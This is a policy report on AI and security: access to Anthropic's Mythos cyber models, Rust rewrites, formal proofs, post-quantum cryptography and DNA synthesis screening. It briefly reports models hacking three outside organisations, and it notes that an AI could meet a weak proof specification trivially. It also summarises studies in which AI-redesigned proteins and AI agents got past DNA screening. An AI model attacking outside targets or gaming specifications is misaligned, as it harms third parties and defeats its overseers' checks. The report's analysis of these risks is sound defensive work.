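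The delay probably did more harm to European officials' understanding of the threat than to European computers. ENISA advises governments and companies but does not maintain the software that hospitals run. A German hospital that uses Windows and Firefox benefits when Microsoft and Mozilla fix flaws, wherever they do the work. A patient-records system from a small local supplier gets no such benefit unless the supplier can use a similar model.

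### How long the lead lasts

In June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. That would give Glasswing's first partners a lead of 8 to 14 months. ENISA similarly forecast that open-weight models would match the best current ones in 9 to 12 months. If these predictions are right, ENISA's five-month wait used up between a third and two-thirds of the lead.

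Defenders may have had no head start on simple flaws. When Anthropic checked the flaws in Amazon's report, it found that several weaker models could also identify them, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. Anthropic used this result to argue that the gap in Fable 5's safeguards was harmless. The result also means that attackers did not need Mythos to find such flaws, so the head start mattered only for harder ones.

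Anthropic's models show how quickly a restricted ability can spread. In a benchmark of cyber tasks on the page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.1 scores 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, a model outside the Mythos class, scores 67.6% with its safeguards removed. Ordinary users get Opus 5.5 with the safeguards on, so those safeguards now provide much of the protection that withholding a model provided in April. This protection doesn't extend to open-weight models, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

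The price has also fallen. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens once their credits ran out. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, which is 68% less. Cheaper searches help small software companies now, and will also help criminals once they have a comparable model.

A four-year backlog is a serious problem when the lead is about a year. In response, Anthropic is moving its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and installing the updates. Many partners already use Mythos to write patches, and the company is discussing with others how to speed up reviews for open-source projects. The evidence so far suggests that the head start works best where one organisation, such as Mozilla, can find a flaw, fix it and send the update to users itself. It works much less well where Anthropic finds the flaw, a volunteer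 has to fix it and thousands of organisations then have to install the update.

Restricting who can use a model also leaves in place the risks from the developer's own testing. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations, one of several cases in which AI systems attacked outside targets.

### Who is left out

After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 members. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The programme therefore reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

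Anthropic has since tried to reach other defenders without giving them direct use of the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the main danger comes from letting people type their own instructions. A product can run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a suggested patch or a security alert, so its user can't ask for an attack. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code this way, with a person approving every patch. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into the tools that hospitals and utilities already use.

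This suits organisations that already buy such tools, but it is less help to a town hospital with no security staff, which may have nobody to review a patch or test whether it disrupts the wards. Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can apply for Defense Access with a photo ID, but they can't get the higher tiers. Even the lowest tier requires an organisation to confirm that it uses multi-factor login and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. Those rules make access less likely to be stolen, but they also exclude some of the organisations with the weakest defences.

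In August, Anthropic announced another $35 million in credits for open-source projects. It has now promised up to $139 million, of which only $4 million is cash. Credits can pay for scans and draft patches, but not for the wages of the maintainers who have to decide whether a patch is right. Maintainers' time is what open-source projects lack most. A public funder that wanted to add to Glasswing would probably achieve more by paying maintainers than by buying more scans.

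### What dependence on a foreign supplier costs

The June order showed that a US decision could interrupt European users' defences. For example, a European maker of power-grid software that scans each update with Mythos 5 before release would have had to delay its updates, release them unscanned or switch to another model from June 12. A US competitor on the government's approved list could have resumed scanning on June 26. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

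The government's letter imposing the order gave no details of its national security concern, as Anthropic noted at the time. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. US officials still help Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access, the tier with the strongest tools, so a European company that wants it to test a power grid must go through a review involving a foreign government.

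Buying from OpenAI doesn't avoid the problem, because the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI complied. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that this should not become "the long-term default". Altman supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical evidence. Both companies therefore share part of the European complaint, but neither can promise that Washington won't intervene again.

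Users also have to trust the supplier with sensitive material. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to check for misuse. A company that scans unreleased software may therefore leave its code, and a list of the flaws in it, with a foreign firm for a month. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic is developing a system that would keep the data on infrastructure the customer controls.

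European governments have reason to arrange alternatives before access is next interrupted, and to pay for patching that doesn't depend on any one model. The EU's access Blueprint addresses the terms on which Europeans can use models like Mythos, which has also prompted calls for Europe to build its own. ENISA's tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models make it easier to switch if one company withdraws a model, but they wouldn't help if a US order covered both companies.

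## Memory-safe code, formal proof and new cryptography

European governments could also depend less on foreign scanning tools if programmers used languages that prevent the most common serious flaws, because nobody would then have to find, report or patch those flaws. Rewriting most existing software this way used to be too slow and expensive, but AI is lowering the cost.

### How Rust prevents memory errors

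The picture library in the earlier example makes one kind of memory error by copying in more data than it has room for. Another kind, called use after free, happens when a program gives back a block of memory but later uses its old address. By then the computer may have reused the block, perhaps to record which users are administrators. If the program writes to the old address, it changes that record, and an attacker who controls what it writes can become an administrator.

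C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems, rely on programmers to avoid these errors. In Rust, a newer language for the same kind of work, the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) checks for them. Each piece of data has one owner, and when the owner finishes, Rust frees the memory automatically, and only once. Other code can borrow the data, but the compiler rejects any program in which a borrower might outlast the owner. Rust catches most overflows while the program runs, stopping it before it writes past the end of a block of memory. An attacker may still be able to use these overflows to crash the program, but not to take it over.

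Programmers can switch off some of these protections in blocks they mark "unsafe", which they need for controlling hardware or calling older C libraries.

The best long-run evidence comes from Google, which began writing new parts of Android, its phone operating system, in Rust and other memory-safe languages. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's new vulnerabilities in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025, according to Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025). The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share did not shrink just because other flaws became more common.

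*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google's engineers had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, and fixed it before release. It compares that rate of 0.2 per million lines with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. One flaw is a very small sample, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, 1.1 per million lines, is about 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate. The real gap may be narrower, since people have had many more years to find flaws in the C and C++ code.

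The flaw was an overflow in an unsafe block of an image library. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Android's memory allocator, which puts forbidden zones around large areas of memory, would have stopped an attacker from exploiting the overflow, so Google still recommends several layers of protection.

Rust has also saved Google's developers time. They spend about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and they undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Teams may have picked Rust for easier projects, which would exaggerate Rust's benefit. But if most of the saving comes from Rust itself, companies have a commercial reason to adopt it that they lack for many other defences.

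### Old code in the age of AI

Google got these results without rewriting most of Android. Old code tends to have fewer undiscovered flaws than new code because people have had longer to look for them, so writing new code in a memory-safe language brings most of the benefit.

AI weakens this argument for leaving old code alone, because it can find flaws that people have missed for decades, like the one in OpenBSD. In November 2026 Google fixed an overflow in a C++ file from 2017 that makes Android's preview images. An attacker could use the flaw to take over a phone without the owner tapping anything. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that 43.6% of active Android devices run versions that no longer receive fixes. Any of those versions that contain the flaw will keep it, though it isn't clear whether all of them do.

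Rewriting old code used to cost too much. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner rewrote Bun, the tool he created for running JavaScript programs, in Rust. Its 535,496 lines had been in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports finishing in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line, not counting Sumner's own time.

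Sumner and Claude first wrote a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust and tried it on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked in parallel. One copy translated a file, and at least two others looked for errors, seeing only the resulting code and not the translator's reasoning. When the copies kept making the same mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one point the copies were overwriting each other's work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands responsible.

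Bun already had a test suite of more than a million checks that did not depend on the program's language. Sumner merged the new version only after it passed every test on all six platforms. Few old programs in hospitals or power stations are likely to have tests that thorough, so rewriting them would probably cost more than 31 cents a line. A public funder could pay for the tests first, which would also make ordinary patches safer to install.

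Even with those tests, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently:

- Zig always ran a certain kind of check, while Rust's version disappears from the finished product. One such line also did necessary work, so a feature failed for users but worked in developers' test builds.
- Claude left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048 or more. This cut the number of file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.
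- Bun used to ignore a stray byte at the end of some text files. The Rust version crashed on it.

Such faults are a nuisance in a developer's tool but could be dangerous in a ventilator or a grid controller. In those systems, the new version would need a long trial alongside the old one, and AI does much less to shorten that trial.

However, the new version fixed 128 bugs, many of them memory leaks and crashes. Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model, so it has an interest in the rewrite looking successful, but outsiders can check parts of the account. Willison (2026), a software developer, found signs of the unreleased Rust version inside Anthropic's Claude Code on a personal computer. About 4% of the new Rust code is unsafe, and Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries, so memory errors remain possible.

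Rewriting code in a memory-safe language also suits a buyer who worries about losing access to a foreign model, because the finished code stays protected even if the US government later cuts off that access.

### Proving that code is correct

Rust doesn't prevent logic errors, such as one that makes a hospital website show a patient someone else's records. More than 80% of Android's new vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory errors. Formal verification can rule out many of these too. Programmers write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the code must do, and then a proof that the code meets it for every possible input, not just the inputs somebody tested. A computer checks each step of the proof.

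The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls programs' access to memory and devices. Researchers at the Australian centre NICTA completed its main proof in 2009. The proof shows that the C code never does anything its specification doesn't allow, and the specification describes how the kernel should handle each request from a program. An overflow would make the proof fail, because the specification never allows the kernel to write outside the right block of memory. Later proofs showed that the specification itself prevents programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission.

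Verifying some 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 for each line of code. At that rate, verifying a program the size of Bun would take more than 1,200 person-years, so engineers have mostly kept full proofs for small, critical components.

A proof also shows only that the code meets its specification. If the hospital's specification only requires users to log in before seeing a record, a proof can succeed even though every logged-in patient can see every record. The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked as described and did not cover timing. A proof of that kind gives no protection against the Spectre attacks, published in 2018, which extract secrets from processors by measuring how long operations take.

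AI can now write very long proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced with Claude in November 2026 ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Verifying software is somewhat different, because the model often has to write the code as well as the proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Those models are more than a year old, and the tasks were much smaller than a kernel, so the results are a poor guide to what today's models could do with seL4.

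Even when proofs become easier to produce, people still have to check the specification. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptography blog, says that Lean proofs in that field depend heavily on how the theorem is worded, and that often only an expert can tell whether the wording is right. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. An AI system looking for the easiest proof may well produce such a program. Public funding for verification, such as the British agency ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, therefore has to pay for people who can write good specifications as well as for proof-writing tools.

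### Why old encryption has to go

AI's mathematical ability makes proofs easier to produce, but it also threatens encryption, because most encryption relies on problems that people believe, but have never proved, to be hard.

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key over an open line, and the browser uses it to check the bank's digital signature. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. It is easy to work out that 3,233 is 53 × 61, but the numbers in common use have 617 digits. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly. Such a computer could also break elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA.

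Nobody has built such a computer, but the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later (NSA (2026)). The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is that an organisation is in trouble if the years its data must stay secret, plus the years it needs to change its encryption, exceed the years until somebody can break its current encryption. A hospital that needs five years to switch and must then keep its records private for another 20 is safe only if the old encryption lasts at least 25 years.

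Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and replaces the vulnerable problems with others that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The US standards institute NIST has standardised ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is very hard in these lattices.

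### The warnings of December 2026

AI has added a second reason to speed up the switch. On December 2, 2026, the NSA told operators of US national security systems to move faster because AI companies had reported discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use. The NSA and two other US agencies said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in use the next day, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

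OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying cryptographic algorithms while testing unreleased models. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the *Financial Times* reported that they do not break RSA-2048. The companies had told the US government and are withholding their methods. They did not name the algorithms, so most European organisations have to set priorities without knowing which of their systems are exposed.

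Both companies have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Because they know what they found, that decision is some evidence of urgency. But they are also prime targets and probably have fewer old machines than a health service. Whitehouse, who also knows something of the discovery, considers Britain's much later deadlines sufficient but advises organisations that can move faster to do so.

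On November 30 Anthropic published papers that included a theoretical quantum attack on the lattice mathematics behind the new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. IBM's Vadim Lyubashevsky told ITPro (*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would fall well short of what the attack needs at the standards' lowest security levels. Trying every possible key of a common 128-bit cipher takes only 2¹²⁸. The attack matters because somebody may improve it, and Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in lattices over the long run, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. The December 5 findings are unrelated to these papers.

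Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a less established post-quantum signature scheme that no production system depended on. The attack recovers keys within hours against a smaller version of HAWK.

None of this is a reason to delay the move to quantum-resistant cryptography. The cryptographer Daniele Micciancio told *Fortune* that organisations that stop would be left with methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. They can reduce the risk with a hybrid, which combines an old and a new method to make one key, so an attacker has to break both. They also need cryptographic agility, the ability to swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding the system. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility the real measure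 of readiness.

### Europe's deadlines

The EU's member states agreed on a roadmap for moving to post-quantum cryptography in 2025. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) gives its main dates, and the NCSC's *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration* gives the dates for the UK.

| | First deadline | Later deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Start by the end of 2026 | Critical infrastructure by the end of 2030 |
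| United Kingdom | Plan by 2028 | Most urgent systems by 2031, everything by 2035 |
| US government | New national security purchases from January 1, 2027 | Federal transition complete by 2030 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Critical systems first | All their own systems in the first half of 2027 |

The EU's dates may become stricter. On November 25 the European Commission proposed a Quantum Act that would let it set binding deadlines, though the European Parliament and the member states still have to approve it. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, does not rule out shortening its own timetable. BSI president Claudia Plattner thinks AI could threaten current methods in the medium term but that the timing is almost impossible to predict, according to Boursorama's *Menaces liées à l'IA au quantique*. Poland has begun an urgent review of how well it follows the EU's recommendations.

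Web traffic is well ahead of these deadlines. Whitehouse estimates that about 70% of British internet traffic has post-quantum protection, and Cloudflare reports 73% for human traffic on its network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Browser makers and large cloud companies could make the change in ordinary updates, so most users didn't have to do anything. The NCSC expects many small firms to get the new encryption from their suppliers, while some larger organisations will need to plan and invest significantly.

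Many devices check a digital signature before they accept new firmware (their built-in software). Someone who could forge that signature could install malicious firmware, and in some devices the part that checks it can't be changed after purchase. The NSA therefore wants buyers to demand post-quantum signatures now, list every place where they use the old algorithms, and isolate what they can't fix. If a hospital buys a scanner in 2027 that supports only the old kind of signature and keeps it for 15 years, the scanner will still be exposed in 2042. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make manufacturers supply security updates, but an update can't help if the signature check is permanently built into a chip. Requiring post-quantum signatures in public purchasing contracts now would cost much less than replacing the scanners early.

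## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Building a virus from its published genetic code almost always requires synthetic DNA, and only about 200 companies worldwide make it in gene-length pieces. This gives governments a narrower point at which to act than they have in cybersecurity, where replacing old code and old encryption means changing millions of machines. Synthesis screening means checking customers and their orders before shipping the DNA.

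### What an order reveals

A researcher who needs a gene can paste its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, into a supplier's website. The supplier makes the molecule and ships it. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) by the US think tank Institute for Progress. Laboratories use such DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies.

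The same service could supply parts of a dangerous virus. Only two highly secure sites, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold natural smallpox, but its genome is online. Stewart points out in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that scientists recreated horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA in 2017. Building poliovirus this way for the first time, in 2002, cost researchers $300,000. IFP puts the price of the same genetic material today at under $1,000. Its writers, who work at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office, and no one asked why they wanted it.

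Building a virus also takes laboratory skill, and AI may be making that easier to acquire. In a trial that Sentinel Bio helped fund, 153 beginners spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Access to mid-2025 language models did not make them substantially better at the full set of tasks needed to synthesise a virus, but the group with access did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, and models have improved a great deal since.

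Sentinel Bio and its research partners compared DNA orders with more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. A DNA order identifies both the customer and the genetic material they want. Almost every biologist buys pipettes, so a pipette order gives no clue to the buyer's intentions. Restricting the special mice used to study coronaviruses would hinder work on those viruses but not on others.

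### How screening works

Software compares each order with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most orders match nothing and go straight to production. If an order matches, a biologist examines it, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. For example, the virus in smallpox vaccine is so similar to the smallpox virus that a vaccine laboratory's order could easily trigger an alert.

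The company's staff then look at the customer's publications and employer, check sanctions lists and ask what the DNA is for. They can fill the order, delay it, refuse it or report it to the police. A virologist with a record of vaccine research would probably get the DNA, while a new customer with a private address and no explanation should not.

False alarms account for much of the cost of screening. Suppose a company receives 10,000 orders a month and its software wrongly flags 1% of them. If a specialist needs half an hour to review each one, the company pays for 50 hours of work a month. At 5%, it pays for 250 hours, more than one full-time job. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) similarly describes the software as fairly cheap and expert review as the larger expense.

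Checking customers has also been slow manual work, but AI is making it cheaper. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. On a new customer's $70 order, that cuts the cost of the check from 20% of the price to less than 2%. A shared credential would reduce costs further, because a researcher who buys from three companies currently has to pass three separate checks.

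### The main tools

Suppliers can choose between two well-known free tools and a range of paid ones sold by defence contractors and start-ups. The free tools are SecureDNA, run by a Swiss foundation, and the Common Mechanism, from IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit in Geneva. The Common Mechanism grew out of a plan by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, and the World Economic Forum. NTI's *Common mechanism prevent illicit gene synthesis* lists, among other aims, letting new DNA companies enter the market without developing their own screening.

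| | SecureDNA | Common Mechanism | Commercial systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Orders leave the supplier in a scrambled form that SecureDNA cannot read | Orders stay on the supplier's own computers | Depends on the product |
| Price of the software | Free | Free | Paid |
| What it looks for | Exact matches with short listed fragments and predicted variants of them | Similarity to known pathogens and toxins | Depends on the product |
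| False alarms | Few, even for pieces only 30 letters long | Harmless relatives of a pathogen may need human review | Depends on the product |

SecureDNA also hides its list of hazards from suppliers so that attackers can't use it as a guide. The Common Mechanism's code is open, so outside experts can find mistakes in it, but attackers can study it too.

Whichever tool they use, suppliers need to know what counts as dangerous. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the main US list has only 63 regulated agents and toxins, or about 150 with those under export controls. Neither list would include a newly designed organism. A consortium of suppliers, toolmakers and scientists has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, but as of June 2026 no government had issued a standard that detailed. Suppliers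 therefore screened against different databases, so the same order could pass at one company and fail at another.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

Screening tools compare orders with known threats, but AI can design a protein that may do the same job as a known one with a different sequence. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues tested whether screening would catch such designs in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. Working only on computers, they used open-source design software to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, then ran them through four screening tools. The tools could not detect the altered versions reliably. After the developers updated their software, it caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to still work.

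The team did not make any of the proteins, so they could not tell whether the missed ones would have been harmful. According to IFP, a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function in later laboratory tests. That makes the remaining 3% less worrying, although the design software dated from around 2023 and newer software may preserve function better. The study also left out the human parts of screening, such as customer checks, which might stop an order that the screening software misses.

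Brady, Lee and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied whether general-purpose models acting as AI agents could help someone obtain DNA from a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026) reports that the models could design functional sequences for such a machine.

In June, Sentinel Bio staff wrote in the IFP guide that AI-enabled evasion was not the most pressing problem, since an attacker could use a supplier that didn't screen. By November, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) warned in Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may have made many current screening protocols inadequate unless developers patch them again. They still expect better screening to work, but say they would give it lower priority if it stopped being robust.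 Some newer tools try to predict what a sequence does instead of checking which known pathogen it resembles, which could make screening less dependent on lists.

### Suppliers that do not screen

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* that companies developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s. Many of the leading suppliers now belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and follow its common protocol. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers of DNA, including short pieces. Others may screen without advertising it.

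A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Experts disputed its methods, but IFP's writers reviewed several unpublished studies and concluded that they support the general finding. Outsiders can't check that conclusion, because the researchers who ran the studies are withholding them to avoid exposing specific weaknesses. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, which helps explain why some suppliers don't screen.

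Analysts disagree about whether screening helps if only some suppliers do it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that a single poorly regulated supplier can defeat the system for everyone. IFP argues that partial screening still helps, because an attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen risks a police investigation with every order. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped police recover stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced the device, although fewer than 2% of cars had one.

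The protection that screening offers depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, and those that do catch 90% of the dangerous ones. If attackers choose suppliers at random, 28% of dangerous orders get through at the first attempt. With only 20% of suppliers screening, 82% would. Even with 80% screening, an attacker who could try three times without consequences would have a 63% chance of success. If suppliers reported the first refused order and the police acted on it, most attackers would not get a second try.

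Sentinel Bio's own model also includes attackers who are deterred before ordering or who identify a supplier that doesn't screen. In that model, screening does little at low coverage, but its effect grows quickly once coverage passes 50 to 60%. Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% coverage by 2030. By IFP's count, China has 33% of gene-length suppliers, the United States 25% and the EU 11%. Laws in the EU and the United States alone would therefore guarantee only 36% coverage. Adding China would bring it to 69%, and about a third of the suppliers elsewhere would still have to screen to reach 80%. These figures are shares of companies, not of DNA sold, so they may understate the importance of a few large suppliers that already screen.

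The LoJack comparison is also imperfect because thieves couldn't see the transmitter, whereas an attacker could probably find out which DNA suppliers screen, because scientists need to know which ones meet the rules they work under. IFP therefore opposes public lists of companies that screen and prefers national laws, under which an attacker has to assume that any supplier in the country might screen.

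### Split orders and benchtop machines

Each supplier sees only its own orders, so if someone divided a dangerous sequence among several companies, each might see a fragment too short to raise suspicion. To catch this, suppliers would have to compare orders without revealing their customers' secrets to competitors, and work on a shared clearing house has only begun. Up to five times as many companies make short pieces as make gene-length DNA, so more companies would have to take part. Monrad and colleagues conclude that screening only gene-length DNA is no longer enough because of new methods of joining short pieces.

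Benchtop synthesisers let laboratories make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. Few laboratories own one so far, but IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* predicts that the machines will become more capable and easier to obtain. Manufacturers can build in a screening check that runs before each job, and modern cryptography lets it work even without an internet connection. Adding the check now would be far easier than retrofitting thousands of machines later. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers, so even a small European grant could make a difference.

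Screening also doesn't stop an attacker who already has a live pathogen and modifies it. IFP considers controlling access to live pathogens about as important, and wants similar checks at the collections that store them and at laboratories that run experiments for paying clients.

### The law in the EU, Britain and the United States

EU law does not yet require suppliers to screen orders. The European Commission proposed the European Biotech Act on December 16, 2025, mainly to make European biotechnology more competitive. IFP describes the package as largely deregulatory but with synthesis screening as a core security provision. In the proposal, the Commission argues that "divergent or absent national rules" on screening products with significant potential for misuse, such as the DNA of dangerous pathogens, are a problem. Common rules would matter in the single market because a strict law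 in one member state does little if its residents can order from suppliers in a laxer one.

The Act consists of a regulation, which contains the biosecurity rules, and a companion directive, which has moved faster. In June 2026 health ministers agreed their position on the directive but held only a first debate on the regulation (Agence Europe, *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*). In November the Parliament adopted its position on the directive's rules for genetically modified microbes, and three-way negotiations are due to start on December 7 (Save Our Seeds, *GM microbes*, 2026). Those talks do not cover DNA screening. Members of the Parliament have tabled at least 857 amendments to the regulation, going by the numbering in the European Parliament's *AMENDMENTS*. Ireland, which holds the Council presidency until the end of 2026, has made the regulation a priority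 (Calea Europeană, *Ministerul Sănătății din Irlanda, la ARPIM Forum 2026*, 2026).

Britain has voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and their customers. IFP reports that Britain's 2025 biological security strategy made mandatory screening a priority, but the government has not yet made it a legal duty.

The United States has gone further, but only for research that receives federal money. A 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screened, but let the companies vouch for themselves. On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced it with a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements:

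- Federally funded life scientists may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 letters or more with software verified by the standards institute NIST, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
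- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, and their whole institution may suffer too.

NIST will also test suppliers and screening software with mock dangerous orders, which addresses the main weakness of the 2024 framework. However, NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts whether the money will arrive in time for the amount of work involved, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report of an article in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, a co-founder of SecureDNA, welcomes the policy but criticises the 50-letter threshold and the exemption of privately funded buyers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that benchtop machines already in use are not covered either. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy these machines back.

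Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to private customers. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Such a law would suit them because it puts the work on DNA suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) similarly notes that the November policy gives duties to suppliers and their customers but not necessarily to AI model developers.

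### Cost and competition

Suppliers' main complaint about voluntary screening is that it rewards rivals who don't screen. Gammack, who heads a company that screens, calls for binding national rules in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Checks cost money, delay some orders and occasionally mean turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips them may win the sale. As with office air filters, the company pays for screening but much of the benefit goes to others.

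The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening in Britain would avoid £3.50 in pandemic harm for each £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. That implies annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million. The benefits are much harder to estimate than the costs, because nobody knows how likely an engineered pandemic is or how often screening would prevent one. But the benefits could be 70% lower than estimated and still cover the costs. The Commission proposed the EU's rules before publishing an analysis of their impact, but promised one in the following months in a reply published by the European Parliament (2026).

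Small suppliers worry that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists this problem, known as regulatory capture, among the main policy challenges. AEI replies that uniform standards help to prevent it. Free software also saves a new company from having to build its own screening system. But the company would still have to pay expert reviewers, and a large competitor can spread their salaries over many more orders. A publicly funded review service for small firms would reduce that disadvantage.

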